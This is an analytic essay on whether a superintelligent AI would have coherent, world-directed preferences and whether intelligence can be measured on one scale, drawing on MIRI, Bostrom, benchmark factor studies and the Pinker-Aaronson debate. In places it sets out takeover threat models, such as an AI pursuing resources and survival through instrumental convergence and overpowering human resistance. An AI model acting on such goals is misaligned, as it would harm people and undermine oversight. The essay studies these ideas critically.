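# Would a superintelligent AI have coherent preferences, and is "superintelligence" a well-defined idea?

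## What exactly is in dispute?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea matters in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, because several writers argue that building such a system would probably end in catastrophe. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Problem*, MIRI's position statement, its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

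Critics have attacked the argument at two points. Some accept that AI may become extremely capable but deny that capability brings consistent goals, or goals about anything people depend on. Others say that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more and more of, so "superintelligence" does not refer to anything definite. Breaking the argument into steps helps show how much of it each objection would remove.

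### The argument in five premises

1. People can build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. Such an AI would have coherent preferences.
3. Those preferences would concern the world that people live in.
4. By default, they would not match human interests.
5. The AI could act on them even if people resisted.

If all five premises are true, a system much more capable than people works steadily towards goals that people would oppose, and it achieves them. "By default" in premise 4 means "unless developers find a method, which they do not have today, for instilling the right goals".

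For premise 1, MIRI points to the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. For premise 4, it argues from how modern AI is made. Developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals down, and MIRI expects the system to end up with an unpredictable stand-in for the goal they intended. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures with, among other things, a taste for sugar. For premise 5, MIRI compares the least a superintelligence could do to the work of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, getting through about two centuries of thinking every week. It concedes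 that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, since experiments take time however quickly the experimenter thinks.

Writers usually combine premises 2 and 3. MIRI holds that a superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour, meaning that it keeps changing the world to bring about one particular outcome in the long run. This combines a claim about consistency (the AI keeps heading for the same outcome) with a claim about subject matter (the outcome is a state of the world). It is useful to separate them because some critics accept one and reject the other. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat them together in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the outline in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue in one chapter that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, and in the next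 that nobody would have intended those ends. In two more chapters, they argue that the machines would do better by taking resources people need to survive, and that they would be able to take them.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The idea in premise 1 goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

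The definition now in general use comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is a little looser than Good's definition, which required superiority in every intellectual activity. Bostrom allows some exceptions and does not say whose interest determines which domains count.

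Neither definition mentions goals. A machine could satisfy the wording of both without pursuing any goal, answering questions when asked and otherwise sitting idle. Premises 2 to 5 therefore need separate support.

In an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom ties intelligence more closely to goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. It is hard to reason about means without an end in view, so the step to premise 2 seems shorter if intelligence is understood in this sense. But an agent could be skilled at serving ends and still serve a different one each day. Bostrom also remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality (the consistent choice of effective means) in every domain, so one of the argument's main defenders leaves a gap between premises 1 and 2.

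### Preference, utility and expected utility

Here, "preference" means only a disposition to choose one outcome over another. Saying that a machine has preferences does not imply that it feels or is conscious of anything.

Take a woman travelling to a friend's wedding. If she drives, she will arrive on time unless she meets a traffic jam, in which case she will miss the ceremony. The train will certainly get her there ten minutes late. She prefers being on time to being a little late, and being a little late to missing the ceremony. A utility function assigns numbers to these outcomes, with a higher number for a more preferred outcome: say 10 for on time, 7 for a little late and 0 for missing it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of a jam is 20 per cent, the expected utility of driving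 is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8,

against 7 for the train, and she drives. If the chance of a jam rises to 40 per cent, driving drops to 6 and she takes the train.

The 7 means that she will give up a certain late arrival for a gamble on being punctual if the chance of success is above 70 per cent, but not if it is lower. It does not measure her happiness. Doubling all three numbers, or adding five to each, would not change any of her choices.

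Preferences are coherent when they are consistent enough with one another for a utility function to represent them. Hers are, but they would not be if she preferred being on time to being late, being late to missing the ceremony, and missing the ceremony to being on time. No set of numbers could represent those preferences, because the first would have to be larger than the second, the second larger than the third, and the third larger than the first. People are more often incoherent in a less extreme way. They drive one week and take the train the next, even though the odds and stakes are the same and they are not indifferent between the two.

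So premise 2 amounts to the claim that one utility function would describe a superintelligence's choices across the situations it meets. Many defenders support it with results called coherence theorems, which they take to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes give up things it values for nothing.

### What a chess engine lacks

Being capable, being consistent and having goals that affect people are easy to confuse, perhaps because competent adults tend to have all three to some degree. A machine can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat, for example, is consistent and its setting affects the people in the room, but it can do very little.

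The chess engine Stockfish is a more instructive case. MIRI uses it as a model of goal-oriented behaviour, which is fair. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, and if an opponent blocks one of its plans, it switches at once to another. It plays far better than any human, and it values a win at 1, a draw at ½ and a loss at 0, which is about as coherent as preferences get. But it ranks only the results of chess games, and these don't include the electricity supply, the opponent's health or the future of the computer it runs on. A losing opponent can pull the plug, and Stockfish will do nothing to prevent it, because no chess move has anything to do with the computer's power supply.

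Stockfish therefore satisfies premise 2 and fails premise 3. It also falls well short of premise 1, since it can only play chess. MIRI itself points out that if goal-orientedness were enough, Stockfish would be a superintelligence.

An AI with a very abstract goal can still be dangerous. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. Pi is as remote from human life as chess, but this AI's preferences are about how many digits a physical machine will actually have calculated, and more computers, more electricity and fewer interruptions all mean more digits. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence: many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Whether premise 3 holds for a system depends on which outcomes its preferences cover, and the topic of its goal can be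 a poor guide to that.

Defenders of the argument sometimes move rather quickly from chess to the world. MIRI describes the danger as an AI playing to win with the physical universe as its board, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the world a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. The analogy illustrates premise 5 well, since the player who looks further ahead usually wins. But it doesn't support premise 3, because treating the universe as the board already assumes premise 3.

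MIRI has a better argument for that step. Companies want AI that can finish long, complicated projects even when unexpected things happen. This takes both skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going when they appear. An AI that has both, and whose projects are in the real world, is close to what premises 2 and 3 describe. This argument gives a reason to expect such systems, which the chess comparison does not, but it doesn't settle whether an AI that persists with each task it receives must also have a single set of preferences across all of them.

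### Where each objection strikes

The critics who deny that intelligence is a single quantity, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, are attacking premise 1. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a detailed recent version of this criticism in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they argue that any way of weighing all those goals and environments to produce a single score would be arbitrary. Besides this conceptual claim, they predict that AI will go on combining superhuman abilities with surprising deficits, which they consider much more likely than a system that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks.

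The two camps' predictions partly agree. MIRI also expects weak AI to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. But it expects the subhuman skills to disappear as systems improve, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their minds and the machines are built differently. If premise 1 fails, premise 5 is in doubt too, because defenders infer the AI's power to overcome resistance from its superior intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that too narrow an idea of intelligence could lead people to miss the arrival of a highly intelligent system whose patterns of thought are unfamiliar.

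The critics who doubt that capability brings coherent goals attack premises 2 and 3. The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the theoretical support for premise 2, denying that any theorem shows what defenders say the coherence theorems show. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, doubts premise 2 on empirical grounds. According to his "hot mess" theory, published in 2023, entities tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, and a single goal describes their behaviour less well.

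In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on language models. They measured what share of a model's error comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a mistake it makes every time. That share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, while the effect of model size depended on the task. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure bears on premise 2 only indirectly, since a system with perfectly steady preferences could still make errors that vary between attempts when acting on them.

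Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes the step from premise 2 to premise 3. His argument, as summarised in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not show that a system is pursuing a goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him about how much the coherence arguments can still establish. Neither objection addresses premise 4, because neither gives any reason to think that if an AI did have coherent preferences about the world, people could live with them.

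A reader can accept one objection and reject the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's arguments so far give no reason to doubt premise 2, because an AI that was superb at chemistry and hopeless at reading faces might still pursue a single aim for years. Someone persuaded by Thornley or Shah can still regard superintelligence as well defined, because their arguments concern what follows from having or lacking coherent preferences and don't depend on how intelligence is measured.

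Sohl-Dickstein's position is harder to combine with doubts about the scale, because the claim that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent requires at least a rough ranking of them by intelligence. Hägele and colleagues use model size as an admittedly imperfect proxy for intelligence, and report a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence. A critic who thinks all such rankings are arbitrary cannot also cite the hot mess theory against premise 2, and would have to rely on Thornley and Shah.

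## Can intelligence be measured as a single quantity?

A single number summarises much of the variation in people's mental ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed that one general factor, g, explained the pattern. Psychologists still argue about what causes g. Anyone who wants to put machines on a similar scale also needs to know how psychologists derive g.

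### How psychologists extract g

Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people ten tests of skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic and remembering strings of digits. She rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and the same spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help to predict the other. In practice, nearly all the correlations are positive. She then finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences in people's scores. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and it is the simplest version of g.

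Its share of the total variance (the standard measure of how much scores differ) depends on the correlations. In the easiest case, where every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, that comes to 4.6/10, or 46 per cent. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would be 10 per cent, the share that any one test contributes. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which compares g with its counterpart in AI, reports that the figure for people is typically 40 to 60 per cent. Many researchers prefer factor analysis, a related method that uses only the variance the tests share.

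The calculation shows that a common pattern exists, but not that a single mental capacity causes it, a distinction Krakauer draws. The pattern is well established. Different sets of tests, built independently, give versions of g that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts school results, job performance and health. But the pattern could have other causes. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap. More recent theories propose that abilities help one another to develop, as reading helps vocabulary.

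### From people to machines

Even if g had a single cause in people, machines would not necessarily differ from people along the same dimension. A factor like g summarises how the members of a group differ from one another. If arithmetic and vocabulary have a correlation of 0.5 among adults, someone two standard deviations above average at arithmetic will, on average, be one standard deviation above average at vocabulary. This pattern does not extend to a pocket calculator, which is far better at arithmetic than any adult but has no vocabulary. The correlation reflects things that people share and a calculator lacks, such as a kind of brain and some years of school.

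Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is obvious that this does not give them human-level general intelligence. They argue that skill at such puzzles correlates with some broader ability only in humans, at best. A critic such as Pinker can therefore accept that g exists in people and still deny that it measures machines on the same scale.

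### One factor among AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on machines, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks (standard tests of AI) in place of mental tests. The early studies disagreed on the number of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three among 29 language models. A year later Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and twelve tests and found one factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance (reported in Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

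Most of the recent results favour one large factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. The formula above gives a similar figure for the average correlation between these benchmarks, which was 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 per cent, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks.

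The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the benchmarks it compared. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). Its widely used Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this pattern by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. For every benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index to its expected score. Epoch AI can therefore compare an early model with a recent one even when the older benchmarks have become too easy to separate the best models.

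However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for only about half of the variance in the data behind the index. This differs from the other studies probably partly because Epoch's tests cover a broader range, including video, computer use and a factory-building game, and because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The share of AI ability that is general therefore depends on which models and tests a researcher includes.

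Epoch also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it do well at long computer tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

### What the AI factor measures

One possible explanation for a large first factor is that newer AI models are generally better across tasks than older ones. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size will correlate with spelling, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Krakauer points out that AI models are not a sample from a natural population, since developers design each one to improve on the last. The models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers aim at benchmarks they already know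 about.

Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores on the factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The sample was too small to rule out chance, as the margin of error ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Removing the effect of release date also removes real progress, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

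The factor may be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. The later group had only four models, so chance could easily produce a change of that size, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

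Zhu's other test better shows how much a single number leaves out. He hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to stand in for paid work, a plain average of the others accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in scores. Describing each model with three numbers raised this to 81 per cent. The gain appeared with simple linear methods but reversed with tree-based ones, which fitted the data worse. Relying on a model's average alone would have lost only a little information.

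Epoch describes two worlds that would both produce such results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Language models fitted the deep world when training on ordinary web text let them outperform specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

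The disagreement resembles the one between Spearman and Thomson, but it has practical consequences. In the contingent world, generalisation gives little support to premise 1 of the risk argument (that people can build AI far more capable than they are), and developers must pay for progress in each domain. That could slow them down but wouldn't necessarily stop them. Epoch sees no limit in principle to the range of tasks developers could train AI to do, as long as they have the money and computing power.

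These studies are evidence that a machine's abilities are related, since a single factor predicts most test scores among recent language models. But only models took the tests, so the factor describes how models differ from each other and can't be used to place a person on the same scale. The tests may also be unsuitable for AI. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most human abilities, and that AI may need a different set, much as children and adults need different tests.

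### A formula for intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a definition of intelligence that does not depend on any group of test-takers. It starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its model, an agent repeatedly acts, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. Always guessing one head wins half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for always guessing none.

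Their measure adds up an agent's success over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

- π is the agent. It is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, whatever has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The goal is part of the environment, since the environment determines what earns reward.
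- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of program halves it.

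An environment with a ten-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an eleven-bit program has 1/2,048. Equal weights are impossible, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, a sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

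The measure has some attractive results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores very low because chess is one fairly complicated environment among many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats those actions, scores higher. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It weights every possible environment by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so researchers could only approximate the score.

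### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a recipe depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter did not think this mattered much. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if given a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. They say this program is short for reasonable machines.

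But K appears in the formula as an exponent, so twenty extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million. Suppose one agent expects a reward of 0.9 in environment X and 0.1 in environment Y, and a second agent expects the reverse. If X takes three bits to describe and Y takes six, their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, and the first agent scores 0.114 while the second scores 0.027. On a machine where Y takes three bits and X takes six, the scores are swapped, even though neither agent has changed.

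*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, even doing nothing, a reference machine can be chosen so that an agent following the rule scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof constructs an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The chosen machine gives this environment such a short description that it carries most of the weight in the score.

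AIXI can score near the bottom in the same way. An environment could give an agent zero reward forever if it starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. If this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

A good learner that only makes predictions recovers from a bad starting point, because it sees the right answer after each prediction and makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that chooses actions may not recover. If it wrongly believes that breaking a rule leads to disaster, it will never break the rule, and so never discover its mistake.

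Leike and Hutter call the resulting scores entirely subjective, even though Hutter helped devise the original measure. They accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. An earlier attempt to identify natural machines as those that other machines can easily imitate failed because the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring a short translation from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

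The result shows that the formula cannot rank agents until someone chooses a machine, and that some choices give absurd rankings. It is sometimes taken to show more than this, but it doesn't show that the machines people would actually consider give different rankings of, say, a mouse and a mathematician. Those machines might well give the same ranking. But the agreement would then come from people's judgement about which machines are sensible, and the formula was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

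### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, thinks most tests measure skill at particular tasks when they should measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two people play chess equally well, but one has practiced for a month and the other for twenty years, the first acquired the skill far more efficiently. With enough training data, a developer can train a system to do well at almost any particular task, so a high score by itself is poor evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

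ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test the difference. It puts an AI into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring divides the number of actions a good first-time human player needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. If the person takes 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI gets 1 per cent for that level. Early results for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate Chollet's point. It scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built it a harness (software that connects a model to a task and manages its memory), and zero on an unfamiliar game.

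Chollet's distinction improves on a simple average of test scores, but it still doesn't give a single quantity, because someone has to decide which new tasks count and what to measure efficiency against. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions that change the game but not the reasoning between them. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also plots scores against cost. A system that needs few actions but expensive reasoning will look more efficient when measured by actions than by cost.

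### Why the weights matter

Chilson and Schwitzgebel turn this difficulty into a general argument. To give a system one score for general intelligence, a researcher would have to divide mental tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure the system on all of them and combine the results. There are many reasonable ways to do each step. One method might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, might give a very different score. They think more research would not fix this, because there is no fact about which score is correct.

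Two made-up systems show how easily their ranking can change. A scores 90 in mathematics, 40 in reading people's emotions and 60 in planning. B scores 60, 70 and 65.

| Weights (mathematics, emotions, planning) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.3 | 65 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 74 | 63 |

B leads with equal weights, but A leads clearly if mathematics counts for more. If the other two subjects share the remaining weight equally, A moves ahead once the weight of mathematics rises from 33 to about 37 per cent.

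Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using people as the standard would not help, because it favors whatever people happen to be good at. Humans find speech easy and long calculations hard, and they do badly in most of the universe, including the deep sea and the inside of the Earth. A dolphin would make the same mistake if it judged people by their ability to communicate through echolocation. It also isn't clear whether vision belongs in the same total as verbal puzzles. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, and leaving vision out would ignore a large part of what minds do.

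The argument against a precise score is convincing, but it is weaker against rough comparisons, some of which Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow. They say that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, which is a ranking that holds under most choices of weights. If A scored higher in all three subjects, no choice of weights could put B ahead. Their argument also relies partly on weak correlations between abilities, since a single number loses a lot of information only when the abilities it combines vary separately. These correlations are strong among language models, so an index of those models loses less information than the argument might suggest. There is no comparable evidence for people and machines together, and the calculator example gives some reason to expect much weaker correlations there.

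### Uneven scores in current models

The best current models still rank differently on different tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, set the record on ARC-AGI-3. But in OpenAI's own table of results, Astra scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent, with both models allowed to use tools. As with A and B, which model is "more intelligent" depends on how much unfamiliar games should count against expert questions.

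An individual score can be just as unstable. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory. The news site EconoTimes still gave both figures in late October 2026.

The harness can also change which model comes first. In July, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2 per cent, against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, Sol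 scored 38.3 per cent, above Opus 5's official result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, provided developers report them and their cost.

So part of the apparent gap in Sol's abilities came from a fault in how the test connected to the model. The score with the better harness is arguably more relevant to the risk argument, since anyone who uses a model for serious work will give it a decent memory. But then intelligence is a property of the model and its software together, and the software can change quickly.

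Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and six months later Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard harness. That fits MIRI's expectation that areas of subhuman performance will disappear as systems improve. It is less clear how far such gains carry over to other tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private benchmark, also made of interactive puzzle games, on which Opus 5 was statistically tied with two models it had beaten or might have been expected to beat. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The benchmark's creator thinks this is consistent with the model having been trained on that type of game. If he is right, some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 reflects the kind of skill gained through targeted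 training that Chollet designed the test to exclude.

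## Is "superintelligence" too ill-defined to reason about?

If no single scale ranks every possible mind, "superintelligence" might seem to be a word for nothing. Steven Pinker argued something close to this in June 2022, in an exchange with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson (2022) published it on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

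### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The argument began over whether larger versions of GPT-3, then a leading language model, would stop making silly mistakes. Pinker thought the bigger question of whether scaling leads to general intelligence was probably misconceived, because he considered "general intelligence" meaningless. He made an exception for g, which he compared to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. He found most other accounts of general intelligence either circular ("smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained) or mystical (a power to solve any problem).

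Pinker himself defined intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy can be clever or stupid depending on whether the team wants to win or lose and which league's rules apply. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce better and better gadgets but no superintelligence.

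That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. Legg and Hutter start from nearly the same definition and then add up an agent's success across environments. Their total depends on arbitrary weights, but the definition allows one agent to succeed in a great many environments, just as a good player can learn both leagues' rules and also do well at unrelated tasks.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead, he described an AI that he thought almost anyone would call superintelligent, one that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a kind of computation, a simulation of Einstein's brain could do this in principle. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John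 von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He said that whether anyone can build such a thing was a question for engineers, and that a person could think it was millennia away without contradiction.

Pinker's first objection was that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many other areas, such as world politics, where he thought only a world government could save mankind. His second was that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a program that tries them all can reach theories only about ten bits more complex by running a thousand times faster, since 2^10 is 1,024. His third was that scientists have to wait for experiments, however fast they think.

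Aaronson replied to the point about search that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts through the possible theories, and would have the extra speed as well. This seems right. Pinker is also right that experiments are slow, as MIRI concedes. That limits what a superintelligence could achieve in a year, but it doesn't make the word "superintelligence" meaningless. Pinker's remark about Einstein's politics shows that one fast physicist would not meet Bostrom's definition, though the group of sped-up experts comes much closer.

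### Incoherent or impossible?

A month later, Aaronson published a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker himself defends g, which correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. She asked, in effect, why it would be unreasonable to extend g well beyond the highest human level.

Pinker replied that g measures only differences among people, within the narrow human range. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, but extending the rating upwards doesn't show anyone how to build a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

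Pinker's argument is stronger, since a pattern among people need not hold among machines. But he also says g probably reflects things like the amount of neural tissue and the speed of its signals. An engineer could increase both in a simulated brain, so Constantin's argument has some force for machines built like people, though much less for language models.

Pinker then clarified that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence was not "physically realizable". He accepted that anyone could define the term, and might even recognise a superintelligence, just as anyone could recognise Superman. People can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but no single "superpower" underlies these abilities.

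Aaronson thought this was a big change of position. He called a concept coherent if people could recognise an instance of it, so a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. If the dispute was now about what is possible, he saw little reason to think human brains were near the limit. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted their size, and evolution never selected for ability in algebraic number theory.

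Pinker doubted this test of coherence, since someone could equally claim to know what a square circle would look like. He also warned against forecasting from imagination. In the 1960s people expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which never arrived because they would be very hard to make and not much use. Even driving had proved harder to automate than he expected, and he saw no commercial reason to duplicate a whole human being. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a machine that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably ask what these jobs have in common and why one device should do them all. Those doubts would be sensible advice for engineers at the start of a century of work, but it would be wrong to treat them as proof that computers were impossible.

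The computer is also a good counterexample to a comparison Pinker made later, in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), where he called artificial general intelligence incoherent in the way that a "general machine" is incoherent. A computer is a general machine in the relevant sense, because changing its program changes the job it does. In the same interview, Pinker predicted that people would probably always have devices that beat them at some challenges and not at others, which still fits the uneven test scores of current models. He also expected separate gadgets for separate problems, which fits less well now that one language model can write software, prove theorems and draft a legal letter.

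### Four complaints

The exchange mixes several complaints about "superintelligence", and they would prove quite different things.

Vagueness is the least serious way for a term to be ill-defined. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but a seven-foot man is still tall. Similarly, if "superintelligence" is vague, there may be systems that nobody can classify, but arguments about Aaronson's colony of sped-up geniuses would be unaffected because the colony is a clear case.

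If intelligence has many dimensions, "twice as intelligent" has no definite meaning and a graph with intelligence on one axis is misleading. This would be a problem for forecasts that extend the line on such a graph. A separate question is whether one mind could still be more intelligent than another, and the dispute over Kevin Kelly's essay, discussed below, depends on the answer.

If superintelligence were physically impossible, the risk argument would fail, because Premise 1 (that people can build AI far more capable than they are) would be false and the other premises would have nothing to apply to. But someone who claims it is impossible needs a reason as strong as the laws of thermodynamics, which rule out perpetual motion machines. Pinker doesn't offer one. He argues that superintelligence would be hard to build and that its benefits are doubtful, which are much better reasons to think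 it is unlikely soon than to think it is impossible.

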